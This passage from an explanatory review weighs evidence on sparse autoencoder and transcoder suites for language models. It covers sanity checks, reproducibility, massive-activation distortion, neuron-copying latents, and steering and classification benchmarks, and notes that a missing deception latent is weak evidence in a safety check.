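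One explanation is that the structure comes from the text. A random network still turns the word "Tuesday" into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can learn a latent that is accurately explained as "the word Tuesday". That latent describes the input rather than anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks may create sparse structure of their own, but they don't decide between the two explanations.

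A different measure did separate the models. For each latent, let $p_t$ be the share of its activity that falls on token $t$. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 3 if it responds equally to eight. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised ones it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way. So SAEs for trained models do contain more than word detectors, but the usual explanation scores don't reveal it. Heap and colleagues trained all these SAEs themselves, so the result is a warning about the scores in released suites and not a measurement of any suite.

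### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the dictionary instead.

The first test used artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so it could in principle have found every direction. When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE found only 3, though it explained about 67% of the variance, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also found almost none.

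In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%. The SAEs found mostly the common directions. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. However, a safety researcher may be looking for something rare, and the variance score barely depends on whether the SAE has found it.

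Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had its decoder fixed at random starting values, and the second had its encoder fixed in the same way. The third and least restricted could change its decoder directions, but only if their cosine similarity to the starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. The table compares ordinary SAEs with the restricted versions that came closest to them.

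| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Random guessing scores 0.5 on the interpretability and detection tests. On detection, the partly random SAE's margin above chance was 86% of the ordinary SAE's. The editing test changes latents to alter one fact while leaving related facts intact, for example making the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

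The mildest of the partly random SAEs can still learn a good deal. A decoder direction that starts at right angles to a feature the model really uses can turn towards it until their similarity is 0.6 without exceeding the limit on its movement. The versions with a fully fixed encoder or decoder are a cleaner test, and they did worse on most measures, explaining 58–60% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on editing. On detection, though, an SAE with a completely random decoder matched the ordinary one, with both scoring 0.70 at an L0 of 225. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance.

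These findings are good evidence that the detection score is a poor measure of what an SAE has learned, and weaker evidence about the other three. Korznikov and colleagues call them a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They did not test transcoders or Gemma Scope's own SAEs, although they used one of the models Gemma Scope covers.

### Training the same dictionary twice

If a dictionary lists a model's real features, training it again from a different random start should give roughly the same list. Researchers usually count a latent as reproduced if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of some latent in the second dictionary. In the toy dictionary from the first section, $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ have a similarity of 0.6, so they would not match.

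Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs for Llama 3 8B in two runs. Only about 30% of the latents appeared in both, according to Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Delisle and Tan found rates of 44–68% in their own, much smaller dictionaries for ten models.

Transcoders seem to have the same problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and required both the encoder and decoder directions to match.

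| Latents in the transcoder | Latents found in both runs | Share of all activity from these latents |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

The number of latents grew about thirtyfold, but the number of reproducible ones only slightly more than doubled. Most of the latents counted in a suite's headline size may therefore depend on the random start if its dictionaries are very wide. The results in the table may not apply to Gemma Scope 2, which uses JumpReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that JumpReLU dictionaries have a substantial number of reproducible latents of a kind their study did not cover.

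Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that individual latents often fail to recur from one dictionary to another, but that groups of latents cover largely the same space. The stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Two dictionaries could therefore contain the same information but divide it differently, so each could be accurate as a whole even if the meaning of a single latent is partly arbitrary. This kind of accuracy doesn't help researchers much, because they study and name single latents.

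### Very large activations

The extremely large activations that Alibaba filtered out when training Qwen-Scope also occur in many other models. They all point in much the same direction, so that direction can account for nearly all the variance (99.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B).

Delisle and Tan worked out how this affects FVU. Let $w$ be the share of variance along the dominant direction. Then

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

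Suppose the dominant direction accounts for 99% of the variance ($w = 0.99$), and an SAE reproduces it perfectly but misses 30% of everything else. The SAE's FVU is $0.01 \times 0.30 = 0.3\%$, which looks excellent. Their own SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B had an FVU of 0.04% overall and 33% outside the dominant direction.

They then measured 50 released SAEs in the same way. A ratio of 1 in the last column means the ordinary score is not distorted.

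| Suite | Model tested | Ordinary FVU | FVU outside the dominant direction, divided by ordinary FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32–42% | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 suite | GPT-2 | 15–18% | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 12–29% | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 5–26% | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | Qwen3 8B | 6–110% | 4–220 |
| Qwen-Scope, largest activations removed | Qwen3 8B | 21–33% | 1.03–1.09 |

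Gemma Scope 2 appears to reconstruct better than Gemma Scope, but much of the improvement could be an effect of the large activations, because the ranges outside the dominant direction are nearly the same, 11–36% and 13–39%. However, the two suites are for different models, and Delisle and Tan tested Gemma Scope 2 only on the 1B, one of the smallest models it covers.

Qwen-Scope has by far the largest distortion, but only on tokens that its makers left out of training. Removing about 0.8% of the activations brought the ratio to nearly 1, so the SAEs are usable if a researcher skips the same tokens. Alibaba has not published its cutoff, and the choice matters most at the latest layer tested. A cutoff of 20 times the median size removed nothing there and left the ratio at 4, while a cutoff of 10 times worked.

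The large activations also affect which latents look important. A common way to rank latents is to switch each one off and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for ten models and checked whether the top 50 latents reappeared in a second run. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, an average of 44 to 48 of them did not reappear, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

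For example, suppose the dominant direction gives the activation $(5,0)$. One latent with direction $(1,0)$ and value 5 rebuilds it. Two latents with directions $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$, each with value 4.17, also rebuild it, because their second components cancel. Both solutions satisfy TopK with $k=2$ equally well, and another run could settle on a different pair. Switching off the first latent of the pair leaves $(2.5,-3.33)$, whose second component is an error in a direction the original activation didn't use. The latent therefore looks vital to the model, although the damage comes from how the SAE rebuilt this vector.

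An L1 penalty would favour the single latent because the penalty would be 5 instead of 8.33. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that came back rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also worked. With an existing dictionary, researchers can leave out the latents that partly align with that direction, which made up at most 4% of the active latents in these SAEs.

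Gemma 2 was the exception: 87% of the top latents in the 2B model and 92% in the 9B model reappeared without any correction. Findings made with Gemma Scope are therefore probably less affected by this problem than findings from Qwen or Llama models. None of the corrections solved the wider reproducibility problem, since the rate for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

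The usual argument for transcoders is that a model's own neurons are too polysemantic to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski questioned this argument by testing how different the latents are from the neurons. Piotrowski has worked on the method and helped build the circuit-tracer library.

Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a latent as a copy of a neuron if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 to those of the same neuron. Such a match is very unlikely by chance, because two random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The neurons in these models can take positive or negative values, and Shabalin and Piotrowski counted each sign as a separate unit. The table gives their results for the layer two thirds of the way through each model.

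| Transcoders | Model | Share of latents that copy a neuron | Share of all activity from these latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 6–9% | 58% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 4B | 9–13% | 64–67% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 12B | 16% | 74% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 83% |
| Hanna's Qwen3 set | Qwen3 1.7B to 14B | 5–12% | 47–58% |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 16–39% | 59–65% |
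| Cross-layer | Gemma 2 2B | 29% | 49% |
| Cross-layer | Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 38% |

Latents that copy neurons are a minority of each dictionary but account for most latent activations in most of the sets, because they are active more than ten times as often as other latents. In Gemma 3 27B, about 97,000 latents copy at most 43,000 signed neurons, which means many neurons have more than one copy. Copies are much rarer in early layers and often nearly absent.

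A copy of a neuron is a real part of the model, so this finding could be good news for transcoders, but the other latents are a problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how closely the transcoder reproduces the way each MLP's output responds to tiny changes in its input. On Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron copies alone, but about 0.05 for all the other latents together. In their TopK transcoders, many of the other latents had also stayed close to their random starting directions.

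Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the transcoder latents that copy these neurons, and removing the latents' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing the contributions of other latents that write to the same place had no strong effect.

One alternative to the transcoder keeps only the strongest neurons on each token and adds a small trained correction to the MLP's output. It changed the model's predictions less than a transcoder did, although its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was worse. This complicates measuring the wait for transcoders, because neurons are available as soon as the model's weights are released.

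The transcoders did better on very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent or neuron that best detected the phrase, then checked whether the passage that activated it most contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with Gemma Scope 2, and for essentially none with neurons. In another case, a word for "red" activated three neurons with several meanings each, while a transcoder latent combined neurons into a cleaner unit for the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features separately.

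The results are for base models and mostly English text. The paper also advises against transcoders with an expansion factor below four, which it says in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, the type most leading open models belong to. The evidence on cross-layer transcoders is only preliminary, but latents that write strongly to later layers were less similar to any neuron, so those long-range connections may not match the real computation.

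### Steering and classification compared with simpler methods

A latent could be useful even if it isn't exactly a part of the model, so another way to judge a suite is by what people can do with it. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for steering. A method has to make a model work a given concept, such as baseball, into its reply to an unrelated instruction. A language model rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean

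$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}},$$

so a reply with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a reply that gets 0 on anything scores 0. SAEs did worse than a set of simple baselines, and simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked best of all. The SAE latents in the test had labels from Neuronpedia, which a language model had written.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B and changed how latents were labeled and steered. For labels, they used the topic tags that users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched a latent to a tag if the latent was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength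 for all of them.

On several forums, the SAEs then scored about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that had been one of the benchmark's reference methods, but still below prompting. The paper's subtitle, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, is therefore true only of some baselines. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven because LoRA's score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also improved on the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, and LoRA might have improved as well.

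Jørgensen and Hansen looked for the topics that Gemma Scope represents well and tested those. Their result shows that the suite contains latents whose labels hold up when someone changes the latents, but not that a researcher who starts with a concept will find a latent for it. The matching also needs labelled text, and a researcher who has it can often use a simpler method.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE latents on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or toxicity, and found that they did not beat ordinary logistic regression. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the tasks with transcoders and neurons on eight models, using the single best latent or neuron for each task. Neurons did at least as well as transcoder latents on every model. Their largest lead was 0.07, on Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

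These tasks measure whether latents are a good shortcut. A classifier trained directly on activations is hard to beat because it can use any direction, so latents can do worse and still be meaningful. But if each latent stood for one concept, a single latent should do very well on a task about that concept, and on these tasks a single neuron usually did better than a single latent.

Google DeepMind published its own negative results on practical tasks in 2025, and by December its interpretability team had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues cite those results and *AxBench* as evidence that SAEs underperform in applications. Two of the classification study's five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had also worked on Gemma Scope, so some of the strongest criticism came from people who had put a lot of work into the method. The team still published Gemma Scope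 2 that December, so it evidently thought existing SAEs were worth having even if improving them was no longer the best use of its time.

### Dictionaries as a source of hypotheses

The best defence of the suites is that a researcher can use a dictionary to guess how a model does something, then test the guess on the model itself. The test doesn't depend on where the guess came from, so the defence doesn't need the claim that latents are a model's true parts. Hanna and Ameisen did this with the "accountant" latents in Qwen3. Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar point about steering, which they call "controlled damage" to the model. They think it is less useful in products, but that successful steering reassures a researcher that a label isn't an accident of the dataset.

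Passing a test supports a finding, but how strongly depends on the test. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs by using them to edit a model's internals, and partly random SAEs passed as often as ordinary ones. They trained a selection over all the latents, which can produce a working edit from latents that mean little individually. An experiment that changes a few latents chosen in advance, and compares the effect with that of changing random latents, is harder to pass by luck.

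The defence is much weaker for negative findings. A developer might search a suite for latents related to deception, find none that respond, and become more confident in the model. But the tests on artificial activations showed that SAEs can score well while missing most of the rare directions, so the absence of a latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. An incomplete suite can still be a useful source of hypotheses, but it can't support a safety check that requires a complete list.

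A researcher can at least find out whether a particular latent depends on the random start by training a second SAE from a different start and checking whether the latent reappears. This would take a small fraction of the compute needed to make a suite. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs, which for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, in about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100.
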